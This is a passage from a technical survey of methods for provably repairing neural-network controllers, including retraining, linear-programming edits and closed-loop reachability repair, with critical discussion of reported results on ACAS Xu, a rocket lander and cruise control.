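In Property 1 the rocket is leaning right and tilting further, so at least one of the two controls must work against the tilt. The forbidden actions are those with $\varphi \ge 0$ and $F_S \ge 0$, which form a convex set. Property 2 is the mirror image for a rocket leaning left.

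The agent is a network with five hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. Its outputs pass through tanh, which maps them into the range from −1 to 1. Although tanh is not piecewise linear, an exact analysis of the ReLU layers is enough to decide whether the agent is safe, because tanh never changes a number's sign and both properties depend only on signs.

Yang and colleagues trained the agents with a standard algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradients, which uses two networks, an actor that chooses an action and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from it. The actor learns to choose actions for which the critic's estimate is high. Only the actor has to satisfy the properties, because the critic does not control the rocket.

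As with ACAS Xu, each round of repair begins by computing the unsafe regions, which are all the states in which the actor chooses a forbidden action. Unlike in the ACAS Xu repair, the algorithm then runs one simulated landing from each corner of these regions. The agent receives a penalty for each forbidden action, normally set to the lowest reward in its original training. The algorithm stores every step of these landings and trains both networks on a random mixture of new steps and old ones from the original training. The old steps help the agent retain its ability to land in ordinary conditions. The algorithm repeats these rounds until no unsafe states remain.

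The ACAS Xu method would instead have moved each forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. For a rocket, this could mean an engine angle slightly below zero, which satisfies Property 1 but does almost nothing to right the rocket. Rewards encourage the agent to find an action that is both permitted and useful. However, the penalty discourages forbidden actions but doesn't rule them out, so proving safety still requires the exact analysis at the end.

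The team repaired three unsafe agents five times each, and all 15 attempts succeeded within two to six rounds. They compared the average reward over 1,000 test landings before and after repair:

| | Change in reward | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | +6.3% to +8.8% | 3 | 302 to 884 s |
| Agent 2 | −8.4% to +4.8% | 3 to 6 | 620 to 1,308 s |
| Agent 3 | −16.5% to +8.5% | 2 to 5 | 446 to 2,633 s |

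(The paper's text gives 332.7 seconds as the shortest time, but its table includes a repair that took 302.0.)

Reward rose in 11 of the repairs and fell in four. Yang and colleagues call the losses trivial, but a fall of 16.5% is hard to call trivial. The average change was zero for Agent 2 and close to zero for Agent 3, so only Agent 1 improved consistently. That improvement may have little to do with safety, since a repaired agent has had more training than the original. A fair comparison would train the original on the same number of extra landings without the penalty.

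It is also hard to tell from the reward figures how well the rocket lands. Yang and colleagues report the change as a fraction of the original reward, $(r' - r)/r$, without listing the rewards. If the original average was negative, a positive fraction would mean that the agent got worse. They also don't report how often the rocket landed or crashed. The proof covers each single action in the listed states, but not whether a series of permitted actions keeps the rocket upright.

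Chance had a large effect on the repairs of Agent 3. One repair took two rounds and raised the agent's reward by 7.3%, while another, starting from the same agent, took five rounds and produced the 16.5% loss. Random choices in the simulated landings and in the mixture of old and new steps can change how training proceeds. An engineer could therefore repair an agent several times and keep the best result, since every successful run ends with the same proof.

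The two tilt properties require opposite reactions in mirror-image states, and the same weights produce both. Training that lowers the engine angle when the rocket leans right can therefore also lower it when the rocket leans left, where Property 2 may require it to rise. The algorithm checks both properties in every round, so it would detect any resulting violation and start the next set of landings from the newly unsafe states.

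## What a repaired network is guaranteed to do

A run of Yang and colleagues' repair loop yields a proof only if the final network passes the exact analysis, because retraining alone proves nothing. The proof doesn't depend on where the weights came from, so it would hold even if an engineer had guessed them.

When a run instead reaches the limit on rounds, the last analysis shows on which inputs the current network is still unsafe. It doesn't show whether more rounds would have helped or whether any suitable weights exist.

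Rounding leaves some doubt even when a network passes the analysis, and it caused research teams to disagree about one ACAS Xu network. A network that satisfies a property by a tiny margin in the analysis might violate it on hardware that rounds differently.

### Does the loop have to end?

Boetius and colleagues studied this question for an idealised version of the loop. In each round, a verifier finds the input with the worst violation. The repair step then looks for parameters that minimise an objective, such as training error, while giving permitted outputs on every bad input found so far. If the procedure ends, the repaired network has the lowest objective value of any safe network, or the lowest among similar safe networks if the repair step finds only local minima.

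Boetius and colleagues proved that the procedure always ends for models whose output is linear in the input, provided that the property is also linear and the inputs form a box or another bounded, flat-sided shape. A linear model's worst violation is always at a corner, and there are finitely many corners. Similar reasoning covers a single ReLU unit. In a network with hidden layers, the worst input can lie anywhere in the box and can move whenever the parameters change, so this argument doesn't apply. They also constructed networks on which the procedure can run forever when the inputs are unbounded. They did not determine whether it always ends for bounded boxes, including those of ACAS Xu.

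Whether the repair loop ends also depends on which bad input the verifier returns. Boetius and colleagues give the example of the model $y = \theta - x$ for inputs from 0 to 1, where negative outputs are forbidden and the repair step keeps $\theta$ as close to zero as it can. The model is safe only if $\theta$ is at least 1. Starting from $\theta = 0$, a verifier that looks for the worst violation returns $x = 1$, the repair step sets $\theta = 1$, and the loop ends. A verifier that returns any bad input might instead return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Each time, $\theta$ rises just enough to correct the latest input, so the loop never ends. Verifiers of this kind still worked well in the experiments on ACAS Xu networks, but Boetius and colleagues have no theorem that explains why.

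None of these results applies directly to the method of Yang and colleagues. It lowers a loss by gradient descent instead of solving for parameters that correct every bad input, and each round trains only on the current unsafe region, so a later round can undo an earlier correction. The published loss can even stall on the one-parameter model above. At $\theta = 0$, the corners of the unsafe region are $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The first gives an output of 0, which is on the boundary, so its target is also 0. The second gives −1, and its target is $\delta$, just above zero. The loss is

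$$L_u(\theta) = |\theta| + |\theta - 1 - \delta|,$$

which has the same value for every $\theta$ from 0 to $1 + \delta$. So $\theta = 0$ already minimises the loss, although the model is wrong on every input above 0. The 35 successes on ACAS Xu suggest that larger networks usually have a way around such stalls, but no theorem rules them out.

### Does a repair exist?

Safe weights are known to exist for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, because ten were safe from the start and Yang and colleagues repaired the other 35. When no repair has succeeded, it is hard to tell whether a safe network exists close to the original. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) defines the repair problem as deciding whether changing at most $k$ of a network's parameters can make it produce only permitted outputs on a given set of inputs.

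The difficulty of repair depends on which values the parameters may take. If each new value must come from a finite grid, the problem is at most one level above NP, the level where Cohen and Strichman had placed repair. If the values can vary continuously, Wurm's upper bound rises to a class of problems about polynomials over the real numbers, because weights multiply each other. With fixed weights, $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ is linear in $x$ on each piece. When the weights are unknown, the formula contains the product $w_1 w_2 x$, and every further layer adds another factor. Wurm conjectures that both bounds are tight but hasn't proved it, so repair could be easier.

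Repair tools often search over continuous weights and then round them, which Wurm points out switches from a problem with continuous weights to one with rounded weights. An engineer who stores a repaired network at lower precision has to verify it again, because the proof covers only the exact weights that were verified. Proving that a network stays safe for every small error in its weights is harder still. Wurm showed that for ReLU networks in which some weights appear twice, this is as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no real solution, even when the permitted errors are tiny.

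Two properties can also make a repair difficult or impossible when their boxes are close together. Suppose the output must be at most −1 for inputs from 0 to 1 and at least 1 for inputs from 1 to 2. No network can satisfy both at $x = 1$. If the second box starts at 1.01 instead, a repair exists, but the output has to rise by 2 over a distance of 0.01, a slope of at least 200. Gradient descent with small steps may take a long time to produce this slope, and moving the output towards safety in one box will tend to move it towards a violation in the other. The tilt ranges in the rocket lander's two properties are 12 degrees apart, which gives the agent room to switch from one reaction to the other.

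### Solving for the new weights

Another family of methods writes safety as constraints on the new weights and passes them to a linear-programming solver. In the network repaired by hand earlier, $y = w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, $w$ starts at 2 and outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. Changing $w$ doesn't affect which units are on, so it is enough to constrain the output at the corners of the two linear pieces. This requires $w < 1.5$, so the smallest sufficient change puts $w$ just below 1.5. The solver finds that value directly, without rounds of retraining.

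In a deep network, changing an early weight can switch later units on or off, which makes the constraints nonlinear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by using two copies of the weights, one to determine which units are on and the other to compute the values. The repair changes only the second copy, so the linear regions do not change, and correcting the corners of each region corrects every input between them. The change is provably the smallest that works within this scheme. However, the method has to list the linear regions, and Boetius and colleagues describe it as limited to two-dimensional input spaces. The result is also no longer an ordinary network, and the paper's conclusion lists converting it back as future work.

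APRNN, introduced in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023), keeps the network's ordinary structure. It changes the weights of one layer, together with the biases of that layer and all later ones. Extra constraints keep each unit in the same state, on or off, at every corner of the input region, so that the network is linear across the whole region. These constraints are stricter than safety requires, so the solver may find no solution even when a repair exists. Like the exact analysis, APRNN scales poorly to networks with many inputs because it works with the region's corners. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that APRNN needed over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to repair a single 16-dimensional region.

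*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) removed the need to list corners. Its tool, PREPARED, bounds the outputs with formulas that contain the unknown weights. If an input $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$, the largest possible value of $wx$ is the larger of $wl$ and $wu$, and two linear inequalities express this exactly for any $w$. In later layers the bounds on $x$ are also unknown, so PREPARED freezes the weights there and adjusts only the biases.

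Any solution PREPARED finds is provably safe, and finding it takes polynomial time. On benchmarks from a 2022 verification competition, PREPARED solved all 423 problems with a single property and 62 of 66 in which the network had to satisfy all its properties at once. Tao and Thakur built two rival methods by adding a verifier to earlier repair techniques, and the better one solved 185 and 48, respectively. But PREPARED's bounds can include outputs that the network never produces, so Yang and colleagues' objection to over-approximation applies here too. The solver may make a larger change than safety requires, or miss a repair that exists.

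### ProRepair and the count of 36 to 8

ProRepair, by Ma and colleagues, also alternates between gradient descent and verification, but it uses fast bounds instead of exact analysis. It divides the network into early and late layers. To correct a single bad input, it looks for a small box of hidden-layer values that the late layers are certain to turn into permitted outputs. It then trains the early layers until the input's hidden values fall inside that box.

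To repair a whole region, ProRepair uses its bounds to estimate the worst input, corrects the network's output for that input, and checks the region again. If the check fails, it halves the region along the input dimension with the largest combination of width and estimated influence on the output, then continues with the pieces. It returns a network only if every piece passes, so its guarantee comes from the check, as it does in Yang and colleagues' method.

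Ma and colleagues tested ProRepair and APRNN on 36 ACAS Xu networks. ProRepair repaired all 36, in 4.4 seconds on average, while APRNN repaired 8. APRNN was the only other method in this experiment, though they present it as the best existing one. Their comparison of repair methods leaves out ART and *Veritex*, which had already repaired all or nearly all of the unsafe networks they were given. APRNN's result therefore doesn't show the state of the field before ProRepair.

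The 36 is also not directly comparable with the earlier successes. Ma and colleagues required the networks to satisfy only Property 2, while Yang and colleagues required every property that applied. For ACAS Xu, Ma and colleagues report success, time and the number of pieces, but not how often the repaired networks agree with the originals, so a network that advises a hard left turn in every situation would count as a success. They explain that the original data are not public, although Yang and colleagues measured agreement without them.

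ProRepair's advantage is clearer for inputs with many dimensions. On an image benchmark, it repaired all 50 regions with 20 dimensions and 41 of 50 with 160, while APRNN could handle at most 9 dimensions. In another test, ProRepair repaired 49 of 50 networks when all 784 pixels of a small image could vary, which is far too many dimensions for any method that stores corners. But each pixel could move by only 0.001, whereas an ACAS Xu property covers a large part of the range of some inputs. Fast bounds are tight only on narrow boxes, and for ACAS Xu, Ma and colleagues had to use a slower verifier that always gives an answer. They say the verifier is the main limit on how far ProRepair can scale.

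| Method | How it finds the weights | Main cost | Input regions handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient descent on corners of the exact unsafe region | Exact analysis in every round | 5 inputs (ACAS Xu), 9 (rocket) |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Linear program on a network with two sets of weights | Listing the linear regions | 2 dimensions |
| APRNN | Linear program with units held on or off | Number of corners | Up to about 16 dimensions |
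| PREPARED | Linear program on output bounds | Size of the layers it edits | Image and language networks, if it edits only the last layers |
| ProRepair | Gradient descent on estimated worst inputs | Repeated verification | 784 dimensions, if the box is very narrow |

All five methods can prove safety for every input in a region. The three that use linear programming run in a single pass and report when their constraints have no solution, while the two that use gradient descent may run until they use up their budget.

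### Outside the boxes

The proof covers only the inputs in the stated boxes. The rocket lander's properties apply when the tilt is between 6 and 20 degrees in either direction, so they don't constrain the agent at 5 or 21 degrees. Retraining can introduce new faults outside the boxes, as Yang and colleagues warn, and the final check would not detect them.

A proof about single decisions also guarantees little about where a series of decisions leads. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, cite the method of Yang and colleagues as an example of single-step repair and object that a state can be safe in itself but leave no way to stay safe. For example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, needs $30^2 / (2 \times 6) = 75$ metres to stop. If an obstacle is 60 metres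 ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet, but no action will prevent the crash because the controller didn't brake early enough.

Single-step repair could handle this case if an engineer wrote a property requiring the car to brake whenever the remaining distance is close to the stopping distance. The boundary is a curve, so approximating it would take many boxes. The engineer would also have to know from which states no action can keep the system safe. For a car, a short formula gives these states, but for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can compute them exactly in every case.

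The objection is weaker against how Yang and colleagues retrain the rocket agent. They simulate whole landings, so an action that causes problems later can lower the reward, but the proof still covers only single actions.

### Repair over many steps

ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues, repairs the closed loop, which is the controller together with the system it steers. From a set of starting states, it computes boxes for each time step that are certain to contain every state the system can reach. When a box leads to an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different action. The new action is acceptable only if every state it could lead to also has an acceptable action, and so on for the required number of steps. If there is no such action, the intervention comes too late, so ReachECO goes back one step and searches one step further ahead. For the speeding car, it would keep going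 back until braking still helped.

A constraint solver then chooses actions that meet all these requirements, preferring those close to the original controller's. ReachECO resumes the forward computation from the first step that the changes affect. If the set of reachable states stops growing without including an unsafe state, the controller is safe for all time. Otherwise, ReachECO may prove safety for a fixed number of steps or return "unknown".

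Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller ReachECO returns is safe over the stated period, and that the procedure always ends, provided the constraint solver doesn't time out. It ends because the number of choices is finite. ReachECO requires a controller that divides the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and applies one fixed action in each. Neither the ACAS Xu networks nor the rocket agent has this form. The controllers in the ReachECO experiments learn by gradient descent, but each is exactly equivalent to a digital circuit. A repair adds a small circuit that corrects the action in the chosen cells and leaves every other cell unchanged, whereas retraining a ReLU network can alter its outputs anywhere.

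In a cruise-control task, the only requirement given to ReachECO was that the car must not hit the vehicle ahead. It made all five controllers safe for all time, taking 19 seconds on average. Given the same requirement, a method that fine-tuned controllers on simulated driving produced none that avoided every collision in testing. In a second driving task, 1,000 simulated runs of the original controller showed no unsafe behaviour, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells, and the controller then passed the analysis. The original may have had a rare fault that the simulations missed, or the over-approximation may have caused a false alarm. Kresse and colleagues can't tell which, because exact analysis of a closed loop is generally infeasible.

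ReachECO also needs a mathematical model of how the system moves, and its proof holds only to the extent that the model is accurate. The experiments use systems with few dimensions, and looking many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. In a smaller version of the cruise-control task, repair took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO kept no record of states from which failure was unavoidable, and 3 seconds when Kresse and colleagues supplied the exact set of those states.
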